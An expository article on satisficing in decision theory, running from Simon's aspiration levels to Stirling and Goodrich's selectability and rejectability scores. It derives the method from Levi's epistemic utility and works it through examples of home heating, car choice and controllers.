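# Satisficing with selectability and rejectability scores: a decision rule for agents with limited computation

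## Choosing the best option and choosing one that is good enough

Satisficing means choosing an option that is good enough, whether or not it is the best. The economist and political scientist Herbert Simon introduced the word in 1956, blending "satisfy" and "suffice". He wanted a theory of rational choice for agents (people, firms, animals, machines) that lack the knowledge or computing power to find the best option. In his version, an option is good enough if it reaches a level the agent has set in advance. From the 1990s onwards, the engineer Wynn Stirling and the computer scientist Michael Goodrich, both at Brigham Young University, worked with colleagues on a version without a preset level. In their version, the agent gives each option one score for how well it serves the goal and another for its drawbacks, and accepts the option if the first score is high enough relative to the second.

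Both versions start from dissatisfaction with the same standard account of rational choice.

### Maximising expected utility

On the standard account, a rational agent picks the option with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number that measures how much the agent values an outcome. An option's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes this as the canonical picture of a perfectly rational person choosing under risk.

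Take someone who is selling a house and has two options. The seller can accept an offer of $15,500 today, or turn it down and wait for a second buyer, who will offer $20,000 with probability 0.6 and $10,000 with probability 0.4. Suppose that waiting costs nothing and that the seller values each outcome at its price in dollars. Then:

- Accepting has an expected utility of 1 × 15,500 = 15,500.
- Waiting has an expected utility of 0.6 × 20,000 + 0.4 × 10,000 = 16,000.

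So the maximising seller waits. The sum is easy because the example supplies everything that goes into it. In general, an agent who wants to maximise expected utility needs:

- a list of all the options;
- all the outcomes that each option might have;
- a utility for every outcome, on a single scale, so that the agent can rank any outcome against any other;
- the probability of each outcome under each option;
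- the time and computing power to work out all the averages and find the largest.

Simon pointed out in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that these demands are heavy. They don't allow for consequences the agent failed to foresee, and Simon saw "a complete lack of evidence" that people carry out such calculations when a choice is at all complex.

An agent may be unable to work out the best option even when it has all the information it needs. A chess player knows the rules, the legal moves and the value of winning, but cannot find the best move by going through every continuation. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, a review of six decades of research, put the number of possible chess games at about 10<sup>120</sup>, more than the estimated number of atoms in the universe. They call such problems intractable, and note that Leonard Savage, who gave expected-utility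 theory one of its standard foundations, explicitly excluded them from the theory's domain. They also list scheduling and capital budgeting as intractable tasks.

### Simon's alternative

Bounded rationality is Simon's term for pursuing goals sensibly with limited information and computing power. The phrase first appeared in his 1957 book *Models of Man*, according to a note in the journal Competition Policy International, which reprinted the 1955 paper. The idea is older. An early draft of that paper, also titled *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1953), presented the model as one for organisms "of limited computational ability".

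The 1955 paper treats those limits mainly as facts about the chooser, and a companion paper from 1956 considers the environment in which the chooser decides.

1. Set an aspiration level, the level that an option must reach for the agent to accept it.
2. Examine options one at a time and take the first that reaches the level.
3. If no option reaches it, lower the level and continue.

Simon's own example is a house seller who regards any price of $15,000 or more as satisfactory and anything less as unsatisfactory. In the example above, this seller takes the $15,500 today and never thinks about the second buyer. Waiting would have failed Simon's rule anyway, because the rule accepts an option only if all of its possible outcomes are satisfactory, and waiting might bring in just $10,000. The seller gets $500 less on average than the maximiser but needs no probabilities. Byron, in *Introduction*,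 the opening chapter of a 2004 collection on satisficing, counts doing without probabilities as one of the two main simplifications in Simon's model. The other is that the agent sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory and does not have to decide how much better one is than another.

Simon himself raised the objection that any sensible seller would rather have $25,000 than $16,000, even if both prices are satisfactory. One of his answers is that offers often come in sequence, and the seller may have to accept or refuse each one before seeing the next. Another is that a coarse scale may be a fair approximation when extra money quickly loses its value to the agent. Neither answer covers a seller who has both offers at once and cares about the difference.

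Simon suggested that, over a series of choices, an agent's aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. An agent that can't find a satisfactory option can also look for options it had not considered. Simon called an agent more persistent the more it relies on widening the search instead of lowering its level.

An agent can also hold several aspiration levels at once. Someone comparing two jobs may care about salary, climate, prestige and how pleasant the work is, and have no common measure for them. Expected-utility maximisation requires such a measure, but someone who sets a minimum for each can check the jobs against those minimums without deciding how much salary a better climate is worth.

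How much work this saves depends on the problem. Simon estimated that in the middle of a chess game, a sequence of sixteen moves, eight by each player, allows about 10<sup>24</sup> legal variations. By searching for a line of play that led to a clearly won position, rather than for the best line, he needed to examine fewer than 100 variations in each of two test positions. This was a rough trial by one person on two positions, but the saving would still be large even if the estimate were off by many orders of magnitude. It does depend on clearly won positions being common enough to find and easy enough to recognise.

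Some later theorists subtract a penalty for the computation used in searching from the utility of the option found, and then maximise the result. An agent following this rule can look like a satisficer because it stops before it has seen every option. It stops when it expects the penalty for further search to exceed the gain, whereas Simon's agent stops when it has found an option that is good enough. Schmidtz pointed out in *Rationality within Reason* (1992) that the two agents need different information even when they stop at the same place. The maximising agent still has to estimate the chance of finding something better and how much better it would be.

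### The trouble with aspiration levels

Stirling, Goodrich and Packard (2002), in *Satisficing Equilibria*, complain that Simon's approach has no good way to set the aspiration level, and they call such levels arbitrary. If the level is too low, the agent settles for less than it could get. For example, a house seller who will take anything over $12,000 sells for $12,500 on Monday and misses the buyer who would have paid $15,500 on Tuesday. If the level is too high, no option is acceptable, and a seller who insists on $25,000 may keep the house. To set a level that is both demanding and attainable, the agent seems to need to know the best attainable result, which satisficing was supposed to avoid having to find.

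An appendix to Simon's 1955 paper supports this last point. In it, Simon works out the best acceptance price for a seller who receives offers day by day. Today's acceptance price should equal what the seller can expect to get by refusing today and acting optimally from tomorrow on. The seller can calculate this price by starting at the last day and working backwards.

In a simple invented example, a house seller gets one offer on each of three days and must sell by the third. Each offer is equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000. On day three the seller has to take whatever comes, which is $15,000 on average, so on day two the seller should refuse anything under $15,000. Reaching day two with the house unsold is therefore worth $16,000 on average, because the seller has a one-in-three chance of getting $18,000 and otherwise gets $15,000, either from that day's offer or, on average,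 by waiting. So on day one the seller should set the level at $16,000, and only an offer of $18,000 is good enough.

The best aspiration level thus changes from day to day, and the seller must calculate expected utility to find it. This requires what Simon calls "virtually complete information" about the probabilities of offers in all later periods. An agent that has this information and can use it has little reason to satisfice.

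Simon knew this, and the appendix also describes a seller who lacks the information. This seller starts with a high price, watches the offers, and adjusts the price up or down until an offer meets it, without calculating any probabilities. This partly answers the complaint, because the seller eventually lowers a price that is too high, and starting high gives some protection against selling too cheaply. But the seller still has no reason to start at one price rather than another, or to lower it quickly rather than slowly. When an offer meets the current price, the seller has little assurance that the price was sensible. Stirling and colleagues consider this the main defect, and they expect it to get worse when several agents decide together, because what satisfies one may depend on what satisfies another.

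### Comparing an option's gains with its own costs

Stirling and colleagues propose dropping the level and asking whether each option's gains equal or exceed its losses. They call a decision that passes this test "intrinsically rational". People commonly judge business propositions this way, and economists have done something similar since the 1930s under the name of cost-benefit analysis.

To place this idea they borrow the three degrees of comparison from grammar: best, better and good.

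In expected-utility maximisation, an agent chooses the best option. To know which option is best, it has to compare every option, which requires a model of the whole problem. An agent that settles for a good option can follow a rule of thumb or an expert procedure because it has worked before. Such rules require little knowledge and no ranking of options, and they often do well. But an agent that has only a rule of thumb cannot check its own performance, because it cannot tell from the rule when the rule fits the situation badly.

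"Better" lies between "best" and "good enough". Stirling and colleagues use it to mean that an option's gains outweigh its own drawbacks, though the word may suggest a comparison with another option. The agent decides separately whether to keep or reject each option, whereas a maximiser makes one decision about the whole collection.

Goodrich, Stirling and Boer (1999) give an everyday example in *Satisficing Revisited*. A driver has followed a slow car for a long time on a nearly empty road, and suddenly notices that overtaking would be easy. Few people would call the driver irrational for having stayed behind, even though overtaking was the better option all along, because following was getting the driver to the destination without taking too much time or risk. On this view, the driver may overtake but does not have to. If the car in front slowed to a crawl, the drawbacks of following would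 outweigh its benefits, and the driver would have to do something else. To notice this, the driver only has to monitor how well following is working, without continually comparing it with every alternative.

How far this rule departs from Simon's depends partly on how one describes it. Goodrich and colleagues call Simon's satisficing the best-known example of the "better" standard. They treat an aspiration level as a threshold that is the same for every option, and their own rule as a generalisation in which the threshold varies by option, so that an option with higher costs must bring higher gains. Three years later, Stirling and colleagues made a sharper distinction. They wrote that an aspiration level is a fixed standard outside the option, so Simon's test belongs with comparisons between options rather than with tests that weigh an option's gains against its own costs. The mathematics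 of the two papers is nearly the same, and the earlier description seems more helpful because it shows exactly what changed from Simon's rule.

Another reason to judge options one by one is that ranking always produces a winner, even when every option is bad. Goodrich and colleagues observe that the best available option is sometimes unacceptable, and a ranking alone doesn't show this. An agent that weighs each option's benefits against its drawbacks can discover the problem and respond by looking for new options or reconsidering what it is willing to do. Stirling and colleagues nevertheless offer their approach as a supplement to optimisation, for problems that are too complex or uncertain to optimise.

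The approach grew out of 1990s work on controlling physical systems that are hard to optimise, and later work on systems of several agents. Stirling (2003), in *Praxeology*, traces it through papers going back to 1991. Its mathematics comes from the philosopher Isaac Levi's theory of when to accept a belief, in which an agent weighs the chance that a proposition is true against the value of the information gained by rejecting it.

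Stirling and colleagues require that the agent be able to express gains and losses in comparable units. Simon's job-seeker, who had separate minimums for salary and climate, did not need to do this. A firm that measures gains and losses in money meets the requirement easily. The driver has to weigh progress towards a destination against lost time and the risk of a collision. These have no ready common unit, so the driver needs some way of constructing one.

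## Giving each option a selectability score and a rejectability score

Selectability measures how well an option serves the goal. Rejectability measures its drawbacks, including the money and effort it takes, its risk, and the loss of anything else the agent would rather keep. Each score is the option's share of a total for the menu, which is the set of options the agent is comparing. Shares have no units, so the agent can compare the two scores even when gains are measured in kilowatt-hours and costs in dollars.

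To build the scores, the agent works through these steps:

1. Sort the options' attributes into those that serve the goal and those that cost something.
2. Weight the attributes and add them up within each class, so that every option has one figure for benefit and one for cost.
3. Divide each benefit by the sum of all the benefits on the menu, and each cost by the sum of all the costs.

Suppose a homeowner with a cold house can afford one improvement before winter and has four plans to choose from. The goal is to lose less heat, and the only cost that matters is the price.

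| Plan | Heat saved (kWh a day) | Price | Selectability | Rejectability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: new windows | 38 | $5,000 | .38 | .50 |
| B: wall insulation | 37 | $2,700 | .37 | .27 |
| C: loft insulation | 22 | $1,400 | .22 | .14 |
| D: thick curtains | 3 | $900 | .03 | .09 |
| Total | 100 | $10,000 | 1 | 1 |

The costs, in hundreds of dollars, are 50, 27, 14 and 9. Benefits and costs each total 100, so the homeowner divides each figure by 100 to get the scores. The homeowner needs no weights because each class has only one attribute. Wall insulation's selectability of .37 means that it accounts for 37% of the total heat the four plans would save.

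Dividing by the totals also sets an exchange rate between heat and money. It makes 100 kilowatt-hours a day weigh as much as $10,000, so one kilowatt-hour a day weighs as much as $100. The homeowner didn't choose that rate; it depends on which plans are on the menu and changes when they do. The homeowner can adjust it with boldness, the number b by which the agent multiplies rejectability before comparing the two scores. Someone who thinks a daily kilowatt-hour is worth only $50 should set b at 2.

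### Why the scores look like probabilities

Like probabilities, the scores are never negative and sum to one, but they don't measure uncertainty. The homeowner could be certain of every figure in the table. The curtains' score of .03 does not mean that they have a 3% chance of working or of being the right choice.

The two scores take their form from Levi's theory of belief, in which the first is a probability. Stirling and colleagues replaced truth with success and information with conserved resources, so neither score measures belief any longer. In *A Theory of Satisficing Decisions and Control*, Goodrich, Stirling and Frost (1998) advise reading the scores as a utility and an "inutility" that happen to have the structure of probabilities.

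The scores measure value, and beliefs enter separately as probabilities. Suppose wall insulation has a selectability of .37 if the winter is cold and .33 if it is mild, and the homeowner thinks a cold winter has a probability of .75. The expected selectability is .75 × .37 + .25 × .33 = .36. Goodrich and colleagues handle uncertainty this way, averaging each score over the possible states of the world.

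The main reason for keeping the scores in the form of probabilities is to put benefits and drawbacks on the same scale. The agent divides one unit of selectability and one unit of rejectability among its plans, so it can't rate every plan highly, because more selectability for one leaves less for the rest. The rules of conditional probability can also be used to describe how one agent's preferences depend on another's.

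The drawback is that shares do not show absolute size. If all four plans saved only a tenth as much heat, their selectabilities would stay the same. Weighing each option's gains against its own costs was attractive partly because an agent could notice when every option was bad. The agent cannot tell this from normalised scores alone, so it has to either check the raw figures too or raise b.

### Several attributes and several judges

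Most choices involve more than heat and money, and the people making them may disagree about what matters. Ayeley Tchangani, at the University of Toulouse, developed a procedure for such cases. *Evaluation model for multiattributes-multiagents decision making* (Tchangani, 2009) applies it to a student choosing among 14 cars, who wants a sporty one for everyday use but can't afford an expensive one. Price is the only cost, and the benefits are acceleration, pick-up (how quickly the car gathers speed in fifth gear), brakes and road-holding.

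The first task is to put every attribute on a common range from 0 to 1. For option u and attribute a:

r(u, a) = (value of u on a − lowest value of a) ÷ (highest value of a − lowest value of a)

Car 11 costs €17,537, while the cheapest car costs €13,841 and the most expensive €21,334. Its scaled price is therefore 3,696 ÷ 7,493 = .493. Acceleration is measured as the number of seconds a car takes to cover a kilometre from a standstill, so Tchangani inverts the times to make larger numbers mean faster cars. This gives car 11 a scaled value of .88. The car gets .98 for pick-up and .75 each for brakes and road-holding.

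Next, each attribute gets a weight w<sub>a</sub>, and the weights within each class sum to one. An option's benefit is the weighted sum of its scaled values on the attributes that serve the goal, and its selectability is its share of the menu's total:

S(u) = Σ<sub>a</sub> w<sub>a</sub> r(u, a)

p<sub>S</sub>(u) = S(u) ÷ Σ<sub>v</sub> S(v)

The sum over v covers every option on the menu, including u. Rejectability, p<sub>R</sub>, has the same formula but with the cost attributes and their weights.

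The student cares equally about the four benefits, so car 11's benefit is the plain average of its four scaled values, .842. The benefits of all 14 cars add up to 7.605, which gives car 11 a selectability of .842 ÷ 7.605 = .111. Its rejectability is .493 ÷ 6.331 = .078.

Few people could say offhand that road-holding deserves a weight of .31, so Tchangani (2009) uses pairwise comparison in *Modeling Selecting and Ranking of Alternatives Characterized by Multiple Attributes*. The method comes from Thomas Saaty's analytic hierarchy process, which is widely used for setting priorities. A judge compares two attributes and answers 1 if they are equally important, 3 if one is moderately more important, 5 if strongly, 7 if very strongly and 9 if extremely, with even numbers for answers in between.

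Suppose the student's mother is helping to pay, and only road-holding and acceleration matter. She rates road-holding strongly more important than acceleration, a ratio of 5 to 1, so her weights are 5/6 and 1/6. The student weights them equally, at 1/2 each. Tchangani averages the judges' weights, which gives 2/3 for road-holding and 1/3 for acceleration. Two people who both chose 2/3 and 1/3 would get the same result, so the average doesn't show that the student and his mother disagree.

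Comparing four attributes in pairs takes six comparisons, and the judge's answers may conflict. She might put brakes above road-holding, road-holding above acceleration, and acceleration above brakes. Tchangani, Bouzarour-Amokrane and Pérès (2012), in *Evaluation Model in Decision Analysis*, avoid this by having the judge pick one attribute and compare the others only with that one. If brakes are six times as important as acceleration and road-holding is three times as important, brakes must be twice as important as road-holding. The judge answers three questions instead of six and cannot contradict herself, but the analyst can no longer spot careless answers by looking for contradictions.

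Tchangani also suggests letting judges submit their weights remotely, without seeing the cars or their figures. This would make it harder to tilt the weights towards a favourite car. But after scaling, the weight on acceleration applies to the whole gap between the slowest car and the fastest, which is only 2.8 seconds over a kilometre. A judge who called acceleration extremely important might change her mind on learning how small the gap is. Judges should at least see the range of each attribute before they weight it.

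When a choice has several objectives, an attribute may matter for one and not for another. Tchangani considers 11 ways of handling municipal waste in a region of central Finland, with two objectives: improving the region's socioeconomic situation and respecting the environment. The number of employees counts in favour of the first objective and is neutral for the second. Acid emissions count against both. He calculates each option's benefit and cost for each objective, adds up the weighted benefits and the weighted costs separately, and divides each sum by the menu's total, as before.

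Changing the weights can reverse a close result. With equal weights throughout, one of the waste plans has a selectability of .096 and a rejectability of .093. When Tchangani makes the socioeconomic objective 80% more important than the environmental one, the plan's selectability drops just below its rejectability.

In the car paper, Tchangani proves that if one option is at least as good as another on every attribute, its selectability is at least as high and its rejectability no higher, whatever the weights. Disputes about weights therefore matter only when each option is better than the other on at least one attribute.

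### Scores from a target and the cost of reaching it

In control engineering, the scores can come from a model of the machine rather than from judges. A controller repeatedly chooses an input, such as the force to apply to a cart, to bring a system to a target state. Goodrich and colleagues base selectability, which they call accuracy, on how close each input would bring the system to the target, and rejectability, which they call liability, on the cost of getting there.

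Imagine a heater that can run at power 1, 2 or 3 for the next ten minutes, in a room that should be at 20°C. The controller predicts that the room will end up 3, 1 or 0 degrees too cold. It then builds the scores as follows:

- **Selectability.** The squared errors are 9, 1 and 0. A small error should give a high score, so the controller subtracts each from the largest, which gives 0, 8 and 9. It adds a small constant, say 0.1, so that no setting scores exactly zero, and divides by the total. The selectabilities are .01, .47 and .53.
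- **Rejectability.** If the cost grows with the square of the power, the costs are 1, 4 and 9, and dividing by their total gives .07, .29 and .64.

Real inputs usually vary continuously, so Goodrich and colleagues use curves instead of lists and divide each curve by the area under it. In their first application, they also spread the scores only over inputs between the one that takes the least effort and the most accurate one. Any input outside that range either takes more effort without bringing the system closer to the target, or leaves the system further away without saving effort.

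The controller calculates new scores at each step from the current state, predicting only a short way ahead. The designer does not need to know how the system will behave later, which is useful when its properties change over time. But the designer's judgements still affect the scores. If the heater's controller used plain errors of 3, 1 and 0 instead of their squares, the selectability of the middle setting would fall from .47 to .40.

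### Sorting mistakes and zero costs

The formulas can be used only after someone has sorted the attributes into benefits and costs. Tchangani leaves that step outside his procedure and thinks it probably depends on the psychology of the people deciding. Stirling and colleagues offer some guidance, saying that the agent should judge selectability without regard to the resources an option uses, and rejectability without regard to whether it succeeds.

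Counting the same attribute on both sides breaks this rule. Suppose the homeowner adds "cheapness" to the benefits and measures it by how far each plan's price falls below $5,000. In hundreds of dollars, the four plans score 0, 23, 36 and 41. If cheapness and heat saved have equal weight, the selectabilities become .19, .30, .29 and .22. The curtains now have a higher selectability than the new windows, although they save less than a tenth as much heat. Their low price, which already lowered their rejectability, now also raises their selectability.

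An attribute can still count toward both scores if it has two separate effects. For example, a waste plant with more employees brings more jobs to the region but also has a larger wage bill. If the plant's net cost already includes wages, though, treating employees as a further cost would count their wages twice.

A related mistake is to treat a missing benefit as a cost. For example, the homeowner might count it against the curtains that they save 35 kilowatt-hours a day less than new windows. The four plans fall short of the windows' savings by 0, 1, 16 and 35 kilowatt-hours. If the homeowner gives this shortfall the same weight as price, the rejectability of the windows falls from .50 to .25 and that of the curtains rises from .09 to .38, though no price has changed. Selectability already includes the difference in heat saved, so adding the shortfall counts it twice. Adding it also makes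 each plan's cost depend on the best plan available, which the approach was meant to avoid.

Some lost opportunities are real costs, however. Goodrich and colleagues treat the payoff from rejecting an option as a cost of accepting it, and interpret Simon's aspiration level as the payoff the agent can expect from rejecting the current option. If buying new windows means cancelling a holiday, the homeowner can reasonably count the lost holiday as a cost. But if the price already represents whatever else the money could buy, the homeowner should not count the holiday again.

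Options with zero rejectability cause a different problem. No value of b can make them fail, because b times zero is zero. In Tchangani's car example, the cheapest car costs €13,841 but has a rejectability of exactly 0, because the scaling subtracts the lowest price on the menu from every price.

Scaling also enlarges the other differences. The most expensive car costs 1.3 times as much as car 12 but has 3.5 times its rejectability. If the student divided the raw prices by their total instead, every car's rejectability would lie between .057 and .088. The four house plans use raw figures because scaling would give the curtains a zero on both scores, as if they did nothing and cost nothing.

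Tchangani lets the judges set the ends of the range, so they can measure prices from €0 and avoid the false zero. Stirling and colleagues usually assume that every option has some cost or risk. This is reasonable for most real plans, but "do nothing" may be an exception. If it saves no heat and costs nothing, it passes at every value of b because 0 is at least b times 0. An agent that includes it should account for the downsides of doing nothing, such as the risk of frozen pipes, before trusting the result.

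### Do people keep separate scores?

Goodrich and colleagues offer their rule as a description of human decisions as well as a rule for machines. Tchangani and colleagues cite psychologists who found that people often consider an option's good and bad sides separately. A rule for machines can work whether or not people think this way.

In an experiment reported in *Choosing versus Rejecting* (1993), the psychologist Eldar Shafir had participants read about two parents in a custody dispute. Parent A was average or moderate in every respect. Parent B had a very close relationship with the child and an above-average income, but also travelled a lot for work, had minor health problems and led an extremely active social life. Some participants decided which parent should get custody, and others decided which should be denied it.

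Most participants chose Parent B on both questions, with 64% awarding custody to B and 55% denying it to B. If the wording made no difference, these figures should add up to about 100%, because denying custody to one parent means awarding it to the other, but they add up to 119%. A choice between two holiday destinations gave a similar result. When participants chose which to book, 67% picked the one with more extreme good and bad points. When they had booked both and had to cancel one, 48% cancelled that same destination.

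Shafir's explanation was that people look for strengths when they choose and for weaknesses when they reject. This fits the idea of separate scores, but separate scores alone would not produce the result. A person who always combined the two scores with the same b would favour the same parent under either wording, and the percentages would add up to 100. For them to add up to 119, people would have to give weaknesses more weight when rejecting than when choosing, as if b were higher when the question asked whom to reject.

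Later attempts to repeat the experiments mostly failed. In *Many Labs 2*, a large collaborative replication project, Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) repeated the custody problem and found a small effect in the opposite direction. FORRT's *Choosing versus rejecting*, an online record of replications of Shafir's paper, also lists as a failure a preregistered attempt from 2021, which tested all eight of Shafir's problems with 1,026 participants. Two problems gave the same result as in 1993, two gave the opposite result and four showed no effect. The results gave some support to a rival explanation, that people give more weight to all differences between options, good or bad, when choosing than when rejecting.

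Shafir and Cheek (2024) replied in *Choosing rejecting and closely replicating 30 years later* that the old descriptions no longer had the good and bad qualities that the theory requires. They tested new attributes in advance, rewrote one of the eight problems, and found the original pattern again. Their result suggests the effect is real for suitable descriptions, but one rewritten problem is weak evidence that people generally keep separate scores.

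## Combining the two scores into a utility and testing each option

Once every option has a selectability and a rejectability, the agent can test the options one by one. An option passes if its selectability is at least b times its rejectability. At b = 1, the homeowner keeps wall insulation (.37 against .27) and loft insulation (.22 against .14), and rejects the new windows (.38 against .50) and the curtains (.03 against .09).

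Stirling and colleagues derive this test from a utility function they adapted from Levi's theory of belief. The derivation clarifies what an agent trades off when it sets b, and which parts of the theory fit actions less well than beliefs.

### Levi's problem: which hypotheses to keep

Levi's inquirer has a list of hypotheses, knows that exactly one is true, and wants to decide which ones the evidence already justifies ruling out. Levi (2005), in *Degrees of Belief*, argues that the inquirer can't decide this by pursuing a single aim. An inquirer who cared only about avoiding error would never rule anything out, because the full list is certain to contain the truth. If the only aim were to gain information, the inquirer would rule out every hypothesis, since each rejection adds information, and would end up believing a contradiction.

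The inquirer gives each hypothesis x two numbers. Q(x) is the probability that x is true, and M(x) is the value of the information gained by rejecting x. Each adds up to 1 over the list of hypotheses, but only Q measures belief. M depends on what the inquirer wants from an answer, such as simplicity or explanatory power. Rejecting a clumsy hypothesis may therefore give more valuable information than rejecting an elegant one, even if the two are equally probable.

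The inquirer gives weight α to keeping the truth on the list and weight 1 − α to information, and looks for the set of hypotheses with the highest expected value. Levi shows that this amounts to rejecting x whenever Q(x) is less than q × M(x), where q = (1 − α)/α. He calls q the index of boldness, because an inquirer with a larger q rejects more hypotheses and runs a greater risk of error.

Olsson (2006), in *Potential Answers*, gives the example of a liquid that will turn red, white or blue after a chemical reaction. The inquirer gives red a probability of .9, white .09 and blue .01. Rejecting any one colour is as informative as rejecting any other, so each has an M of 1/3. At q = .3, the inquirer rejects any colour with a probability below .3 × 1/3 = .1, which leaves only red. At q = .2, the threshold falls to about .067, and the inquirer keeps both red and white. The inquirer would keep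 blue only at a q of .03 or less.

Levi evaluates sets of hypotheses so that an inquirer can accept answers like "red or white". In an earlier theory, which he and the philosopher Carl Hempel devised independently, the inquirer could only accept a single hypothesis or suspend judgement about all of them.

Levi also caps q at 1. He requires that no answer containing an error be worth more than an error-free one, so α must be at least 1/2. After dropping a constant and rescaling, keeping every hypothesis, which means learning nothing, is worth 1 − q, and keeping none, which means believing a contradiction, is worth 0. If q were above 1, the inquirer would therefore prefer the contradiction.

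### From truth and information to success and resources

Each part of Levi's theory has a counterpart in the version by Stirling and colleagues:

| | Levi's inquirer | Stirling and colleagues' agent |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps or rejects | hypotheses | options |
| Tries to avoid | error | failure |
| Also wants to | gain information | conserve resources |
| First score | probability of being true | selectability |
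| Second score | value of the information gained by rejecting | rejectability |
| Multiplier | q | b |

They adapt a remark by the philosopher Karl Popper, who wrote that science looks for "interesting truth". Their agent looks for efficient success.

In this version, rejecting an option frees the resources it would have used. Stirling and Moon (2001), in *A Praxeology for Rational Negotiation*, set the amount freed by rejecting option u equal to its rejectability, p<sub>R</sub>(u). Stirling and colleagues give this amount as 1 − p<sub>R</sub>(u) in one sentence, but this must be a mistake, because their utility formula works only with p<sub>R</sub>(u).

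Stirling and Felin (2016) keep the basic idea in *Satisficing, preferences, and social interaction*, where they describe a trade-off between conserving resources and the risk of a failed decision, which they call "neo"-satisficing.

### Deriving the utility

Let K be a set of options the agent is considering keeping, and suppose for now that the agent knows option u would succeed. Keeping K then has two kinds of value.

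The first is avoiding failure, which the agent does if u is in K. Let I<sub>K</sub>(u) be 1 if u is in K and 0 otherwise. This treats all failures as equally serious.

The second is conserving resources. By rejecting every option outside K, the agent saves their total rejectability. The rejectabilities of all options add up to 1, so the saving is 1 minus the total rejectability of K.

The agent gives the first kind of value a weight of α and the second a weight of 1 − α:

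φ(K, u) = α I<sub>K</sub>(u) + (1 − α)(1 − Σ<sub>v∈K</sub> p<sub>R</sub>(v))

This is the praxeic utility of keeping K when u would succeed. The name comes from praxeology, the study of efficient action. An agent that knew which option would succeed would normally keep that option alone, but usually it doesn't know. It therefore averages over the whole menu, using selectabilities as weights:

Σ<sub>u</sub> p<sub>S</sub>(u) φ(K, u) = α Σ<sub>u</sub> p<sub>S</sub>(u) I<sub>K</sub>(u) + (1 − α)(1 − Σ<sub>v∈K</sub> p<sub>R</sub>(v)) Σ<sub>u</sub> p<sub>S</sub>(u)

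In the first sum, I<sub>K</sub>(u) is zero for every option outside K, so only the options in K count. The last sum equals 1, because selectabilities add up to 1. This leaves:

α Σ<sub>u∈K</sub> p<sub>S</sub>(u) − (1 − α) Σ<sub>u∈K</sub> p<sub>R</sub>(u) + (1 − α)

The final term is the same for every K, so the agent can drop it without changing which set comes out best. It can also divide by α, as long as α is above 0. The result is:

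Σ<sub>u∈K</sub> [p<sub>S</sub>(u) − b p<sub>R</sub>(u)], where b = (1 − α)/α

The expression in square brackets is the option's net score. The utility of keeping a set is therefore the sum of its members' net scores.

Suppose the homeowner considers keeping wall and loft insulation, with α at 1/2 and so b at 1. The two plans have a total selectability of .59 and a total rejectability of .41. If either of them would succeed, keeping them is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × (1 − .41) = .795. If the windows or the curtains would succeed instead, it is worth ½ × (1 − .41) = .295. The average, weighted by selectability, is .59 × .795 + .41 × .295 = .59. The shorter formula gives .59 − .41 = .18, which is the same average after subtracting the constant ½ and dividing by ½.

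The averaging is one of two steps in this derivation that are easier to justify for hypotheses than for actions. Exactly one colour is right, and Q gives each colour's probability. But all four house plans would save some heat, so there is no single successful plan for the homeowner to be uncertain about. Stirling and colleagues accept that more than one option may succeed, and describe selectability as a degree of "success support". The average then gives more weight to options that serve the goal better, but it is not an expected value in the usual sense.

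The other is the treatment of resources. An inquirer who rules out blue gains that information at once, but a homeowner who crosses the windows off the list hasn't saved $5,000, because the homeowner was going to pay for only one plan. For the same reason, leaving both kinds of insulation on the list doesn't cost $4,100. Yet the formula adds up the rejectabilities of all the options kept, as if the agent were going to pay for every one.

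Neither problem seriously weakens the test itself, which someone could defend directly as a comparison of benefits and costs. But they do suggest that the derivation supports the test less strongly than Levi's argument supports his.

### Finding the best set to keep

With four plans, the homeowner could keep any of 16 sets, including the empty one. These are some of them at b = 1:

| Plans kept | Total selectability | Total rejectability | Praxeic utility |
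|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B (wall insulation) | .37 | .27 | .10 |
| B and C (wall and loft insulation) | .59 | .41 | .18 |
| B, C and D (both, and curtains) | .62 | .50 | .12 |
| A, B and C (both, and windows) | .97 | .91 | .06 |
| All four | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The homeowner doesn't need to go through the sets, because each plan adds the same net score to any set that includes it. The best set contains every option with a positive net score and none with a negative one. An option with a net score of exactly zero makes no difference, so the sets with and without it tie. Levi breaks such ties in favour of the largest set, and Stirling and colleagues also take the largest. This gives the satisficing set:

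{u : p<sub>S</sub>(u) ≥ b p<sub>R</sub>(u)}

An agent with 20 options can find this set with 20 tests, although there are more than a million sets it could keep.

A controller that chooses from a continuous range of inputs can't test them all, but Goodrich and colleagues show that it often doesn't have to. If the selectability curve bends downwards throughout, like an arch, and the rejectability curve bends upwards, like a bowl, the inputs that pass form a single unbroken interval, so the controller only has to find the two ends. The heater with three settings shows a similar pattern. At b = 1, the middle setting passes (.47 against .29), while the lowest fails because it does too little (.01 against .07) and the highest fails because it costs too much (.53 against .64).

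Praxeic utility measures the value of keeping a set of options, not of taking a single act. The .18 in the table is the value of leaving wall and loft insulation on the list, not of buying either or both. Stirling and colleagues say that their theory maximises only when choosing this set, and that the options in it need not be best in any respect. A critic could reply that the maximising has only moved from options to sets.

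An inquirer can also leave the answer at "red or white" until the experiment is done, but the homeowner has to choose either wall or loft insulation before winter and so needs another rule to decide between them.

### Why something always passes when b is at most 1

Stirling and colleagues prove that the satisficing set is never empty if b is 1 or less. If every option failed, p<sub>S</sub>(u) would be less than b p<sub>R</sub>(u) for every u. Each score sums to 1 over the whole menu, so adding up these inequalities would give 1 < b, which contradicts the condition on b.

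This guarantee is convenient for a machine that must act at every step, but it holds however bad the options are. A similar argument shows that at b = 1 at least one option almost always fails, however good the options are. If every option passed, every selectability would be at least as high as the matching rejectability. Since both sets of scores add up to 1, they would then have to be identical.

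Because the two scores are shares of the menu's total benefit and total cost, an option's selectability divided by its rejectability equals its own benefit per unit of cost divided by that of the whole menu. Together, the four house plans save 1 kilowatt-hour a day for every $100. Loft insulation saves 1.57, wall insulation 1.37, windows 0.76 and curtains 0.33. At b = 1, a plan passes if it saves at least as much per dollar as the four plans together. At least one plan always passes, and at least one fails unless all the plans are equally good value.

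This weakens the claim that the test judges each option only by its own benefits and costs. The agent can test each option separately once it has the scores, but it needs the whole menu to calculate them.

### Setting b

Writers have given b names that seem to contradict each other. Levi first called his version the degree of caution. He changed this to boldness at the suggestion of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, because the number goes down as caution goes up. Goodrich and colleagues call b rejectivity, Tchangani calls it the index of caution, and Stirling and Moon use both "caution" and "boldness".

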